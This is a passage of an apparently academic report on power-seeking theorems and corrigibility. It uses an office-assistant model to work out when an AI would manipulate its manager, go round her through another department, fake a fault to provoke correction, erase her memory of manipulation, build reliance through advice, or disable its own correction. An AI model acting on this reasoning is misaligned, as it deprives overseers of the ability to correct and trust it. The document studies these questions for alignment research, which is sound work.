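In the office example, the difference is even smaller than the limit. Suppose the assistant earns nothing until it finishes a project, and project rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In Won over, it can choose the best of the five projects, which is worth 5/6 on average. In Left alone, it can either take A or talk to her first and choose any of the five one step later. The better of these options is worth 1/2 + γ²/3 on average. At γ = 0.99, the averages are 0.8333 for Won over and 0.8267 for Left alone.

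So an assistant that can change the manager's attitude at any time gains almost no POWER by doing so now, but it would lose a good deal by giving up the ability. Suppose it can accept a transfer to a second overseer, who permits only project A and whose attitude it cannot affect. Accepting leaves it with one project and declining leaves it with five, so 4/5 of each orbit of world-only goals with distinct rewards strictly favour declining. The theorems therefore give a reason to keep influence over the manager, but no general reason to use it early.

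This may not make the manager any safer. If C is the best project, the assistant must still win her over before submitting it. It can wait until its last chance to talk to her, when its situation is the same as in the model with one meeting. Until then, an observer would see the assistant protect its access to the manager without trying to change her attitude.

Winning the overseer over early can even reduce the assistant's options. Suppose the assistant can talk to her at any time, but once it has won her over, her attitude never changes back. If its goal may depend on her attitude, it has six possible outcomes while it waits and only five after it has acted. Without discounting, POWER is 6/7 before and 5/6 after. For world-only goals, POWER is the same before and after, because the outcome it gives up is project A with her attitude unchanged, and A remains available.

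When future rewards are discounted, early influence can still be optimal for some goals but not for others. Suppose the assistant could finish A immediately, but winning her over would delay every project by k steps, during which it earns no reward. With uniform rewards, the probability that influence is strictly better is 4γᵏ/5. At γ = 0.99, this is 79 per cent for a one-step delay and falls below half at 47 steps.

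*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an AI adviser that can only talk. In this model, a sufficiently patient adviser does better by building influence early. A person follows its advice in a share ε of their decisions and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. This share is part of the state, and the adviser's messages can raise it. The adviser's reward is the person's approval, which increases with ε because people who rely on an adviser question its answers less. In each round, the adviser can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance.

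Building reliance thus gives up some approval now for more later. When ε is 0, a message that builds reliance lowers approval by c in the current round and raises ε by η. If reliance doesn't fade, this adds αη to approval in every later round, where α is the approval gained per unit of reliance. Those discounted gains sum to αηγ/(1 − γ), which exceeds c exactly when γ is greater than c/(αη + c). In Oberman's example α is 1, η is 0.01 and c is 0.1, so the threshold is about 0.909. By Oberman's formulas, an adviser with γ = 0.95 would build reliance for the first 64 rounds, until the person followed its advice about 47 per cent of the time, and then give only the most helpful answers.

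The office assistant can wait because it needs the manager's permission only when it submits a project. Oberman's adviser earns more reward in every round in which the person relies on it, so it gives up some reward each round it waits. Its reward depends directly on the person's attitude, so its goal is about minds. The result covers only this reward and doesn't count how many goals would lead to the same behavior.

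### Going round the overseer

In the model with one meeting, suppose the assistant can also get its project approved by another department without asking the manager. This makes all five projects available without changing her attitude. In 4/5 of the orbit, an assistant with a world-only goal and distinct rewards still prefers having five projects available to having one. But it is indifferent between persuading the manager and going through the other department, since both make the same projects available.

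If goals can distinguish every outcome, including how the approval came about, there are eleven outcomes: one from leaving her alone and complying, five from persuasion and five from the other department. With distinct rewards, compliance is best for 1/11 of the orbit, and persuasion and the other department are each best for 5/11, so persuasion is no longer best for a majority of goals. It is still best for five times as many goals as compliance, because the other department's outcomes share no state with those of persuasion or compliance and the conditions of Theorem 6.13 still hold.

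The theorems predict no tendency towards either persuading the manager or going to the other department, because the five outcomes of one are a copy of the five outcomes of the other. If the other department also approved a sixth project, more goals would favour going to it than persuading the manager. The reverse would be true if it approved only three.

Honest and forged trial results also count equally if both would lead the manager to permit all five projects. The theorems describe a tendency to get past the block, and one way the assistant can do that is by changing the manager's mind.

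### The prediction and the looser claim

The theorems therefore predict that most goals favour influencing an overseer when her attitude blocks outcomes that a different attitude would allow and the agent could lose the chance to change it. If the agent can make the same outcomes available in another way, the prediction applies to all the routes taken together, not to persuasion in particular.

The five-project model doesn't support the claim that most agents want control of human goals as such. An assistant with a world-only goal has no use for the manager's attitude once it has finished its project. Until then, any attitude that permits the project is enough, including one under which she permits it for good reasons. The assistant also has no reason to change any of her attitudes that don't block the project.

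The looser claim also leaves out steps that Thorstad separates. The first is that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents will in fact pursue power, which doesn't follow from the first because an agent may have several goals that conflict. Thorstad's example is that money would help with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also values fairness and the welfare of others. The third, which arguments for catastrophe depend on, is that agents will pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity.

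A reward function for the office already includes everything the assistant cares about. If the assistant strongly disvalued manipulating the manager, every outcome reached that way would have a low reward, and leaving her alone could be optimal. In the theorems, such a goal is one member of an orbit that also contains goals giving those low rewards to other outcomes. Counting these goals doesn't show which of them a real agent would have. Even for goals that favour influence, the model covers only one change in one person's attitude, which falls far short of Thorstad's third claim.

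A gain in the assistant's POWER also does not show that the manager has lost any. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats what Turner and colleagues had admitted, that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking tends to disempower others. If the manager refused B to E only because of a mistaken belief about the new software, honest evidence would raise the assistant's POWER from 1/2 to 5/6 and might also get her a project she likes better. Flattery that made her permit the same projects would raise the assistant's POWER by the same amount.

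Tarsney gives an example in which several people have complete power at once. Some friends ordering a pizza are so deferential that each would accept any toppings another suggested. Each can therefore bring about any order, so none has power at the expense of the rest. Tarsney expects power to become at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not defer to each other, but leaves a formal account to future work.

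Oberman proves a result of this kind for the advice model, where a person's power is the best outcome they can guarantee themselves, whatever the adviser says. If the adviser can recommend anything the person could do unaided, then a higher ε never raises this guarantee and may lower it, whatever the person wants. The proof assumes that advice has no effect on what people do when they aren't following it. This excludes a driver who hears an unexpected direction, guesses that there is traffic ahead and chooses a third route. The guarantee is also a worst case, so a person with a helpful adviser may do better. And because ε is only how often the person follows the advice, the result does not cover an assistant that changes the manager's priorities. Oberman leaves such changes to future work.

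## What changes if the overseer can rewrite the agent's policy?

The manager in the five-project model can refuse a project, but she can't change what the assistant will try to do next. Developers can usually change an agent's policy by retraining it or replacing its instructions. The new policy may lead the agent to states that rank low under its original goal.

An agent that accepts correction is called corrigible. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. In 2021 Turner published a small model in which a reward-maximising agent has difficulty meeting either part of this description.

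### A ten-step episode

The agent can be in one of three places, A, B or C, and starts in B. The episode lasts ten time steps, and the agent's whole reward depends on its final state. After the first step, the overseer will replace the agent's policy with one that goes to A and stays there, unless the agent chose an action called "disable" at that step. If it chose "disable", it can move freely between A, B and C until the episode ends. Otherwise, it ends up in A.

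An agent that expects to become a different agent is hard to model. Turner avoids this difficulty by treating the overseer's correction as part of the environment. The agent knows it will have to follow the new policy unless it disables the correction, and it evaluates that future with its original reward function.

In Turner's terms, an agent is weakly corrigible to a correction if at least one of its optimal policies does not start with "disable", and strictly corrigible if none of them starts that way. A weakly corrigible agent may therefore be indifferent between disabling the correction and allowing it, so it might still disable it.

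How many goals make an agent corrigible depends on whether the reward function can assign different rewards to reaching A after being corrected and reaching A after disabling correction. If it can, there are four possible final states: A after correction, and A, B or C after disabling it. Allowing correction is strictly optimal only if the corrected state has a higher reward than each of the other three. Four distinct rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways, 6 of which give the corrected state the largest reward. If two or more states tie for the largest reward, no permutation makes the corrected state strictly best, so the share is zero. Allowing correction is therefore strictly optimal for at most 1/4 of the permutations of any reward function.

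If the difference doesn't affect the reward, only three outcomes matter. Disabling never reduces the reward the agent can get, because it can still go to A afterwards, so no goal makes it strictly corrigible. It is weakly corrigible if neither B nor C has a higher reward than A. When one outcome is uniquely best, this holds in 1/3 of the permutations, and disabling is strictly better in the other 2/3. Turner gives 1/3 as an upper limit, but ties can raise the share. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0, A is among the best outcomes in 2/3 of the permutations.

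With n places instead of three, the two fractions become 1/(n + 1) and 1/n. For n = 5 they are 1/6 and 1/5, the same as the shares of goals under which the office assistant had no reason to influence a manager who permitted only project A. An agent that cares only about final states faces the same obstacle whether the overseer will force it to go to A or permit only A.

Turner later added that even the corrigible agents in this count are less useful than they sound. If an agent is strictly corrigible to A, then A was the best outcome by its own standard before the correction. Unless several outcomes tie for best, a correction that changes the outcome gives the agent a reason to resist. A designer who is unsure whether A or B is right would therefore have to give the two exactly equal rewards, which Turner considers unnatural.

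### Accepting every correction

Overseers want to be able to correct an agent partly because they don't yet know which correction they will want. So the agent should accept a correction to A, B or C, whichever the overseer chooses.

Suppose first that the reward function ignores whether the agent has been corrected. The agent is weakly corrigible to A only if it values A at least as highly as B and C, and the same condition applies to B and C in turn. It can therefore be weakly corrigible to all three only if their rewards are equal, in which case every policy is optimal and the agent effectively has no goal. Strict corrigibility is impossible even for one correction, such as C, because C's reward would have to exceed any reward the agent could get by disabling correction. The agent can still reach C after disabling correction, so C's reward would have to exceed itself.

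A commenter on Turner's analysis illustrated the conflict with a hallway that has a switch. The agent should walk right while the switch is set to R and left while it is set to L. If the overseer changes the switch to L and then back to R, the agent passes the same spot in both directions. No ranking of places in the hallway can explain this, because the agent would have to value the place on its right both more and less than the place on its left.

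A reward function that does take correction into account can make the agent strictly corrigible to all three. For example, it could give rewards of 6, 5 and 4 for ending in A, B and C after a correction, and 3, 2 and 1 for ending in them without one (own illustration). Even the worst correction then earns more reward than anything the agent could achieve by disabling correction. Of the 720 ways to assign six distinct rewards to these states, 36, or 1/20, rank every corrected state above every uncorrected one.

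Now suppose the same agent has an overseer who intends to leave it alone. If she does, it can earn at most 3. It earns at least 4 if she corrects it, so it has a reason to make her do so, for instance by faking a fault. The same ranking of final states that made the agent accept correction from an overseer who wanted to correct it now makes it seek correction from one who doesn't.

Turner describes this as a conflict with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, consistency conditions on preferences between gambles. An agent that satisfies them acts as if it maximises the expected value of one fixed utility function. But a strictly corrigible agent with no motive to manipulate would have to rank final states differently in different environments.

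One commenter replied that the reward function could distinguish a third kind of ending, in which the overseer never corrects the agent but still could. The agent's reward would be adjusted at the moment of correction to compensate for the change in goal, a technique known as utility indifference. Suppose the agent could get 3 under its original goal without correction, and 10 under its new goal after correction (own illustration). Deducting 7 at the moment of correction makes the total 3 in both cases. If the designer also sets the reward below 3 for every ending in which correction has been disabled, the agent has no reason to disable correction or to provoke it.

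The commenter still thought Turner's conclusion was correct, and gave an example. Suppose the overseer will decide on a correction at the second step anyway. The agent could manipulate her into it at the first step and then erase her memory of the manipulation, and the final state would be the same. A reward that depends only on the final state cannot favour leaving her alone. Turner agreed that manipulation would still be weakly optimal under the compensating reward, which falls short of strict corrigibility in spirit.

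### Steering the overseer towards another correction

In Turner's model, the overseer makes the same correction whatever the agent does. Turner calls this the most important simplifying assumption. Real overseers choose a correction after watching the system and reading what it tells them, so the agent may be able to affect their choice. In the terms used earlier, the correction depends on the attitude state θ, which the agent can change.

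Suppose there are ten outcomes, and the overseer will correct the agent's policy to produce outcome A unless the agent intervenes (own illustration). The agent can influence her beliefs or priorities to get her to choose any of k outcomes, including A. It can also disable the correction and choose among all ten itself. Its goal is world-only, with ten distinct rewards, and neither kind of interference reduces its reward.

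The agent's favourite outcome is A for 1/10 of the orbit, and then it doesn't need to interfere. For (k − 1)/10 of the orbit, its favourite is one of the other outcomes it can steer the overseer towards. For the remaining (10 − k)/10, it can get its favourite outcome only by disabling the correction.

| Corrections the agent can bring about (k) | No interference needed | Steering is enough | Only disabling works |
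|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/10 | 0 | 9/10 |
| 5 | 1/10 | 4/10 | 5/10 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 9/10 | 0 |

In every row, 9/10 of goals give the agent a reason to interfere. As the overseer becomes easier to influence, the share of goals that require disabling the correction falls, and the share that give the agent a reason to influence her rises by the same amount. So an overseer who sees agents stop fighting corrections cannot conclude that they have become more corrigible.

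Turner draws the same conclusion in general terms. The more the correction varies with the state of the world, the more likely some available correction is to suit the agent's original goal. In the extreme case, the agent can get everything it wants by having the overseer correct it in just the right way. Resistance to correction and manipulation of the overseer both arise because some other outcome usually satisfies a fixed goal better than the one the overseer would have chosen.

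The table shows when steering is sufficient, but the agent may not prefer it even then. If disabling has no downside, it is optimal for all ten possible favourites, because the agent can reach any outcome afterwards. Steering is uniquely best only if disabling has a downside, such as a risk of getting caught or the loss of the overseer's help.

Suppose the ten outcomes have rewards of 1 to 10 and disabling the correction reduces the agent's reward by 1.5, while steering carries no penalty. An agent that disables the correction gets 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, so it does this only if none of the k outcomes available through the overseer is worth 9 or 10. For k = 5, the chance that the five outcomes include neither of the top two is (5 × 4)/(10 × 9) = 2/9. Otherwise the agent wants the best of the five. One time in five that is A, and the agent leaves the overseer alone. The rest of the time it steers.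 Steering is therefore strictly best for 28/45 of the orbit, or 62 per cent, disabling for 10/45, and leaving the overseer alone for 7/45. The penalty cuts the share for disabling from 50 to 22 per cent, and most of the goals that no longer favour disabling favour steering instead.

Steering would lose this advantage if it took more effort than disabling. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, likewise argues that the choice between removing overseers and influencing them depends on how much effort each takes. In a closely related example from *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), an AI has begun an action that a person will ask it to stop. It earns nothing if it stops, so its best choice is to ignore the request. If designers make the request impossible to ignore, the AI still has a motive to avoid being stopped, and its best choice becomes an action labelled "unplug".

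If a goal can also depend on whether the overseer corrected the agent, there are k endings in which she corrected it and ten in which it disabled her. With distinct rewards, leaving her alone is best for 1/(k + 10) of the orbit, steering her for (k − 1)/(k + 10) and disabling her for 10/(k + 10). Even when the agent can bring about all ten corrections (k = 10), disabling her is still best for half of the orbit, because some goals favour ending up uncorrected for its own sake. Turner conjectures this ratio more generally in *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*: if one branch offers n options and another offers m, with m no larger than n, the first should be optimal for at least n/(n + m) of every orbit.

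### How much control the overseer keeps

Weak and strict corrigibility concern one correction at a time. Turner's follow-up, *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, proposes a graded measure of how much the overseer's initial policy can affect the agent's policy at a later time. The measure is the maximum mutual information between the two policies (the number of bits learned about one by knowing the other), taken over probability distributions on the policies the overseer could think of following.

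In the ten-outcome example, suppose each outcome corresponds to one policy that the overseer could install. If the agent doesn't interfere and she can install whichever she wants, the measure is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The measure is 0 if the agent disables the correction, or if it steers her to the same correction whatever she would otherwise have done. Steering and disabling therefore score the same when they leave her with no influence over the result. Always copying the overseer's movements doesn't raise an agent's score, because its policy stays the same throughout.

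Turner uses this idea to separate manipulation from persuasion. Suppose a seller talks to two people, one who likes red shoes and one who likes blue. If each buys the color they like, their choices still depend on what they want. If both always buy red, the seller has overridden their wishes. Persuasion need not lower the measure, because the overseer can still choose policies that ignore the persuasion. The office assistant's trial results could be persuasion, if they inform the manager's choice, or manipulation, if they are part of a campaign that gets the same approval from her whatever she cares about.

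The follow-up illustrates the measure with a room whose walls can be red or blue. The overseer can reprogram the AI through a terminal unless the AI has disabled the terminal. For almost every reward function over states, the AI's optimal policy is to force one colour on the room, so the overseer has minimal influence over the AI's later policy.

A high score does not guarantee that correction will be useful. An agent that always adopts the opposite of what the overseer specifies could score as highly as one that complies. Turner also notes that an agent could score well even if it killed the overseer just before changing its policy as she had asked. One commenter imagined 10³⁰ good policies and 10⁵⁰ bad ones. The measure is about 166 bits if the overseer can install any of the bad policies but none of the good ones, and about 100 bits if she can install only the good ones. Turner presents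 the measure as one part of corrigibility and warns against training a capable AI to maximise it.

### Rewarding more than the final state

Another commenter objected that Turner's impossibility result depends on what counts as an outcome. If an outcome is the whole trajectory, including the agent's actions, a reward function can penalise the "disable" action directly, so two trajectories that end in the same place can have different rewards. The commenter added that people often care how something happens as well as what results, and that corrigibility is a preference about methods.

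Turner had considered such a penalty and called it a "hacky prohibition". It rules out one bad action by name, so someone must first identify every action that would have the same effect. This is manageable in a model with a single action called "disable", but much harder for manipulation, which can consist of ordinary sentences. The commenter replied that the proof may show such prohibitions are necessary. Rewards over whole histories also weaken the counting argument, since they allow many more goals than rewards over states.

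Turner looked instead at attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals, compared with if it had done nothing. For example, there could be three such goals, each scoring 1 in a different one of the three places and 0 elsewhere (own illustration). If the agent does nothing and the overseer corrects it to A, it is stuck there and can achieve only the goal for A, so its scores are 1, 0 and 0. If it disables the correction, it can go anywhere, so its scores are 1, 1 and 1. The average difference is 2/3, and a large enough weight on this difference makes disabling the correction a bad choice.

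The same penalty also discourages the agent from seeking a correction. If the overseer would have left the agent alone, doing nothing gives scores of 1, 1 and 1, and provoking a correction to A again changes those scores by 2/3 on average. The penalty can work in both cases because it depends on the environment's dynamics, while an ordinary reward function ranks outcomes the same way in every environment. But Turner finds that the method leads agents to allow shutdown only in a fairly narrow range of situations, mainly those where doing nothing leads immediately to shutdown. Turner also finds that it falls far short of making agents reliably accept changes to their policies.

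In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi builds a version of this penalty into a larger design with five separate utility functions, for deference, preserving access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. Their weights set a strict order of priority, so no amount of success at the task can make up for a loss on a higher-ranked function. Nayebi proves that this makes an agent corrigible in the off-switch game, a model in which a person may turn the agent off, including versions with several steps and incomplete information. The design always ranks the task reward below preserving access to the switch, whereas a random permutation of rewards is as likely to put high values on disabling the switch as on preserving it.

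In 2023 Turner added a warning to both the original analysis and *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, calling each "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objects to treating a reward function as a trained system's goal, because a reward function usually determines how training updates the system's network. The fractions of 1/4 and 1/3 describe agents that optimally pursue the goals being counted, however they came to have them.

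## Does counting "most goals" still make sense when goals can be about minds?

Every fraction so far depends on which goals are counted. The theorems take one goal and add every goal made by reshuffling its rewards among the states. If the states are rooms, these goals are about which room the agent is in, but if a state also records what a person believes, many of them are about her beliefs.

In the office with 24 states, suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 to the 12 states in which the software is reliable and 0 to the others. The manager is wrong about the software in exactly 12 states too, so a permutation turns this goal into the goal "the manager is wrong about the software", and the two count equally. The orbit has 2,704,156 members, one for each way of picking 12 states out of 24. Only 20 of them are world-only goals, because a world-only goal has to reward three of the six world parts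 whatever the manager thinks. Most of the others reward arbitrary sets of states that nobody could describe in a sentence.

Counting goals is easier to defend when the permutations rearrange whole world outcomes. In the five-project model, swapping A with C turns a preference for renewing the software into a preference for one of its replacements, and an office might want any of the 120 possible rankings. The figure of 4/5 comes entirely from such goals. Permuting the six detailed outcomes also produces goals that depend on attitude. For example, a world-only goal might assign 5 to project A under either attitude and 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the other projects. Its orbit has 360 members, but only 24 of them value A the same under both attitudes.

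When the manager permits only A, including goals about her attitude barely changes the share of goals that strictly favour influence (5/6 instead of 4/5). The difference is larger when she permits more projects. If she permits four of the five from the start, 1/5 of world-only goals strictly favour influence, compared with 5/9 of goals that can depend on her attitude. In four-fifths of the cases that make up that 5/9, the assistant's favourite outcome is a project she would have permitted anyway, but with her mind changed.

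Some goals about minds are ordinary, such as a teacher's. Another is to serve the overseer's wishes as they were before the agent influenced them, which is probably the goal a careful designer would want. Suppose the manager originally wants either project A or project B, and the state permanently records which (own illustration). With five possible projects, that makes ten outcomes. The designer's goal gives 1 for delivering the project the manager originally wanted and 0 otherwise. Its orbit has 45 members. One of them rewards the assistant only for delivering A when the manager wanted B, or B when she wanted A. The theorems give that goal the same weight as the designer's.

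### Rewards built from features

Turner has conceded that it is unrealistic to assume the set of goals is closed under permutation. Designers reward things they can observe, such as eating dots in Pac-Man or scoring a touchdown. Most permutations of such a reward assign high and low numbers to states without any simple rule, so nobody could specify one in an environment with a trillion states.

Turner therefore analysed rewards that are weighted sums of a few features and permuted the weights instead of the states. In one example, an agent that goes left can stop on a blank square or a triangle. If it goes right, it can stop on a blank square, a circle or a star. The original theorems guarantee that going right is optimal for at least half of every orbit. If the reward depends only on the shape under the agent, there are three weights to permute, and the guarantee rises to two-thirds.

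This works only if swapping two features has the same effect as swapping the matching states. Suppose the features are the agent's coordinates, and it can reach (−1, 0) and (−1, −1) on the left or (1, 0) and (1, 1) on the right. If both weights are −1, the agent goes left. Swapping two equal weights changes nothing, so no member of this orbit favours going right. Very coarse features can also weaken the tendency. If the only features are "alive" and "dead", as many weightings favour death as survival.

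The signs of the weights in a reward function also matter. Turner considers an agent trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II against a fixed opponent, with a reward that is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If any weight is positive, the agent learns to gather that resource, which requires staying in the game. If all the weights are negative, it learns to throw its resources away, and losing afterward doesn't reduce its reward.

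An overseer's stated approval is a feature that designers can easily observe. Suppose the manager permits project A without enthusiasm, but approves of everything once the assistant has won her over. This example is original to this report and uses three projects for brevity.

| Outcome | Continuity | Savings | New functions | Stated approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone, A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
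| Won over, A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Won over, B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Won over, C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Without the last column, winning her over is strictly better whenever continuity does not have the largest weight. With distinct weights, that is 2/3 of the orbit, and the two options tie on the rest. With the last column and any positive weights, winning her over is strictly better for the whole orbit, because the assistant can deliver the same project and also get her approval. The result reverses if the weights are −1, −2, −3 and −4 in some order. Leaving her alone is then better for 14 of the 24 orders, winning her over is better for 4, and the two tie for 6.

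No designer would penalise approval, so it is reasonable to exclude negative weights. Turner and Tadepalli's multiple-swap theorem allows such restrictions as long as its permutations never take a goal outside the restricted set. Permuting positive weights leaves them positive, so the set meets this condition.

The features also exclude the goal "the manager is wrong about the software", because none of them records whether her belief is true. But they still allow goals about her stated approval, which the assistant may be able to raise most easily by changing her mind.

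Allowing more goals can also make the tendency disappear. Turner points out that this happens if rewards may depend on everything the agent does as well as on what it observes. In the five-project model, suppose the assistant can request any project under either attitude, and a manager it has left alone responds to every request by approving A (own illustration). If the requests can affect the reward, each choice at the meeting leads to five possible histories. With distinct rewards, exactly half of the orbit favours each choice. A claim about most goals therefore depends on first deciding what goals can be about.

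### From a count of goals to an agent's behaviour

Thorstad raises two objections that would apply even if every goal in the orbit were a sensible one. The one he calls premise shifting starts from the claim that the argument for catastrophe needs, which is that many agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. In Thorstad's view, the theorems mostly support a later claim, that an agent with such a goal would resist being shut down. They don't explain why it would have the goal in the first place. More POWER only puts an agent in a better position to get what it wants, which may be something benign, such as saving the whales.

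This objection is weaker against the five-project model, where influencing the manager is itself the step that gives the assistant more options. The argument therefore needs no further step to get from keeping options open to acting on a person. But, as before, giving the assistant more options need not be a loss for her.

Thorstad's other objection is that permutations are motivationally inert, meaning they play no part in what moves an agent to act. He uses the eight-state environment from Turner and colleagues and starts from a goal that favours shutdown.

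| Goal | Off | Start | Left hall | P | Q | Right hall | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Off and Y swapped | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Off and P swapped | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the original goal, the agent switches itself off at every discount rate γ. With the second goal, it goes right if γ is above 1/3, and with the third it goes left if γ is above 2/3. For an extremely patient agent, shutdown is uniquely best under only 321 of the 1,680 distinct permutations. But the other 1,679 permutations have no effect on an agent that has the original goal.

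Thorstad thinks the most natural way to make the count relevant is to say that the agent is lucky, because with slightly different training it could easily have had one of the permuted goals. He replies that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and it isn't plausible that he could easily have had those values the other way round. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, helping her is best under only 6 of the 24 permutations, but the swap is no more plausible, because the number of crimes listed had no influence on how he came to have his values. Thorstad's Dreamland example makes a similar point by adding harmless states to the environment. In the same way, an overseer could hold any number of false beliefs, and listing them doesn't make an agent more likely to want her to hold one.

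The best reply is that the permutations represent an observer's uncertainty about the agent. Turner and colleagues note that people may know an agent's environment without knowing exactly which reward function it will optimise, for example because they don't know what extra rewards its developers added to guide learning. If an observer has no reason to think the agent favours one outcome over another, every permutation is equally probable, and the share of the orbit is a probability. In the five-project model, the observer should assign probability 4/5 to influence being strictly better for the assistant.

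A developer who has trained the assistant knows more than that. Suppose training produces the intended goal, under which A is best, with probability q, and otherwise produces a random order of the five projects (own illustration). Influence is then strictly better with probability (1 − q) × 4/5, which is 8 per cent at q = 0.9 and 0.8 per cent at q = 0.99. The theorems provide the 4/5 but have no bearing on q. Thorstad believes that a highly intelligent system with reasonably good training data would reliably learn that disempowering people is worse than shutting itself down, in other words, that q is high. Tarsney points out that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

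Failed training need not produce a random goal, either. In the discussion of *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, one commenter argued that the only non-arbitrary way to weight goals is by how often actual training produces them. The commenter also expected agents to value similar outcomes similarly, and most permuted goals don't fit that pattern. This is a serious criticism of the count, but it doesn't show that the goals training is likely to produce by mistake are harmless. A positive weight on stated approval is close to what a designer might intend, and in the feature model it made influence optimal for every goal in the orbit.

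### Which kind of power is control over an overseer?

Tarsney makes the appeal to ignorance precise, partly in answer to Gallow and to Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Tarsney's "random agent" maximises expected utility, with a utility function drawn from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. Exchanging the utilities of any outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged. Every region of possible utility functions has positive probability. And the agent almost surely doesn't value all outcomes equally. If two options are equally good, the agent picks one at random.

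Tarsney measures the agent's power in a situation by the set of lotteries it can bring about from there, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. One set can be larger than another in several ways.

| Relation | What the more powerful situation offers | How a random agent chooses between the two |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other offers, and more | More likely to choose the more powerful |
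| Interiority | Every lottery the other offers, and every small change to those lotteries | Chooses the more powerful with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | A copy of the other's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and more | At least as likely to choose the more powerful |
| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy, and every small change to the lotteries in it | More likely to choose the more powerful |

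In Tarsney's terms, convergence is absolute for interiority, strict for inclusion and permuted interiority, and only weak for permuted inclusion.

An office version of one of Tarsney's examples shows why permuted inclusion guarantees so little. If the assistant leaves the manager alone, she picks A with probability 1/2, B with 1/3 and C with 1/6. If it talks to her, it can choose between two lotteries, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and one with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping A and B in the original lottery gives the first of these two, so talking offers more. But compared with leaving her alone, both lotteries only move probability from A to B. An assistant that prefers A to B therefore leaves her alone, one that prefers B to A talks to her, and a random agent is equally likely to do either.

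In the original five-project model, control over the manager satisfies inclusion for world-only goals. If the assistant leaves her alone, it gets A for certain, and if it wins her over, it can get A or any other project. But control over her does not satisfy interiority, because an assistant whose goal ranks A first can't do better than getting A for certain. The goals that rank A first are the 1/5 that tied earlier.

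The ties disappear if the manager is slightly unpredictable. Suppose that, left alone, she picks A with probability 0.96 and each of the other projects with probability 0.01 (own illustration). If the assistant wins her over, it can choose the project. This satisfies interiority, so every world-only goal that isn't indifferent between all five projects now strictly favours influence, even one under which A is best.

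For some goals, though, the gain is tiny. Suppose the rewards are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a failed attempt at persuasion ends the project with a reward of 0. If A is worth 5, leaving her alone is worth 0.96 × 5 + 0.01 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 4.9 on average, so the assistant attempts persuasion only if the chance of failure is below 2 per cent. If A is worth 1, leaving her alone is worth 0.96 × 1 + 0.01 × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2) = 1.1, and the threshold rises to 78 per cent. So even absolute convergence doesn't show that most agents would take a serious risk to control an overseer.

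If the assistant can value A differently under her old and new attitudes, leaving her alone offers an outcome that winning her over does not. The original model then satisfies only permuted inclusion, a weaker condition. Tarsney's general result therefore guarantees only an even chance of influence, and the stronger figure of 5/6 comes from counting the outcomes directly.

Tarsney discusses a similar complication, in which agents care about their own actions and may be averse to seeking power for its own sake. Absolute convergence would then fail, since the aversion could be arbitrarily strong. Weak and strict convergence might survive, because an observer who knows nothing about the agent has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it. This symmetry is implausible when the agent is an assistant whose developers trained it not to manipulate people.

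Many situations can't be ranked, as in the earlier choice between a manager who lets the assistant veto a project and one who lets it name a favourite. Tarsney explains this by how easily agents are pleased. An agent that likes nearly every outcome mainly wants the power to prevent the few bad ones, while an agent that dislikes nearly every outcome mainly wants the power to bring about the few good ones. An observer who doesn't know which sort of agent it is can't predict which kind of influence it will prefer.

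An agent's choices become easier to predict as it approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation is better, whatever the agent's utility function. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because expected utility changes continuously with the available lotteries. An assistant that has won over the manager has absolute power over the five projects, which is why the result in the model is so clear. Outside the model, one person's approval rarely settles everything an agent cares about. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be much less useful for predicting behavior in a world where many agents hold power, seeking it is risky, and even the strongest agent has no prospect of controlling everything.

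### Three biases, and what people add to an agent's options

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) also starts from random desires but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Gallow assumes that each possible world has the same expected value to the agent, that values above and below this average are equally likely, and that the values of different worlds are independent. A world includes the agent's own choices, because real agents can care about how they reach a result. The count therefore includes goals about minds and methods.

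Under these assumptions, any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one. In the five-project model, "leave her alone and do A" beats "win her over and do B" for half of all goals. In the discussion of the draft, Gallow described two opposing effects on plans that seek power. Such plans are more numerous, which favours the early step they share, but they may also be less predictable, which counts against them. A commenter then objected that what matters is how the agent begins, not which of two complete plans it prefers. Five of the six plans in the model begin by winning the manager over, so the probability that the agent begins this way is again 5/6.

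Predictability matters because the first of the three biases Gallow derives is towards acts that leave less to chance. If the values of worlds are normally distributed, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared outcome probabilities. An act with one certain outcome has a spread of 1, and an act with two equally likely outcomes has a spread of about 0.71. The certain act is therefore more often the best available act, and also more often the worst.

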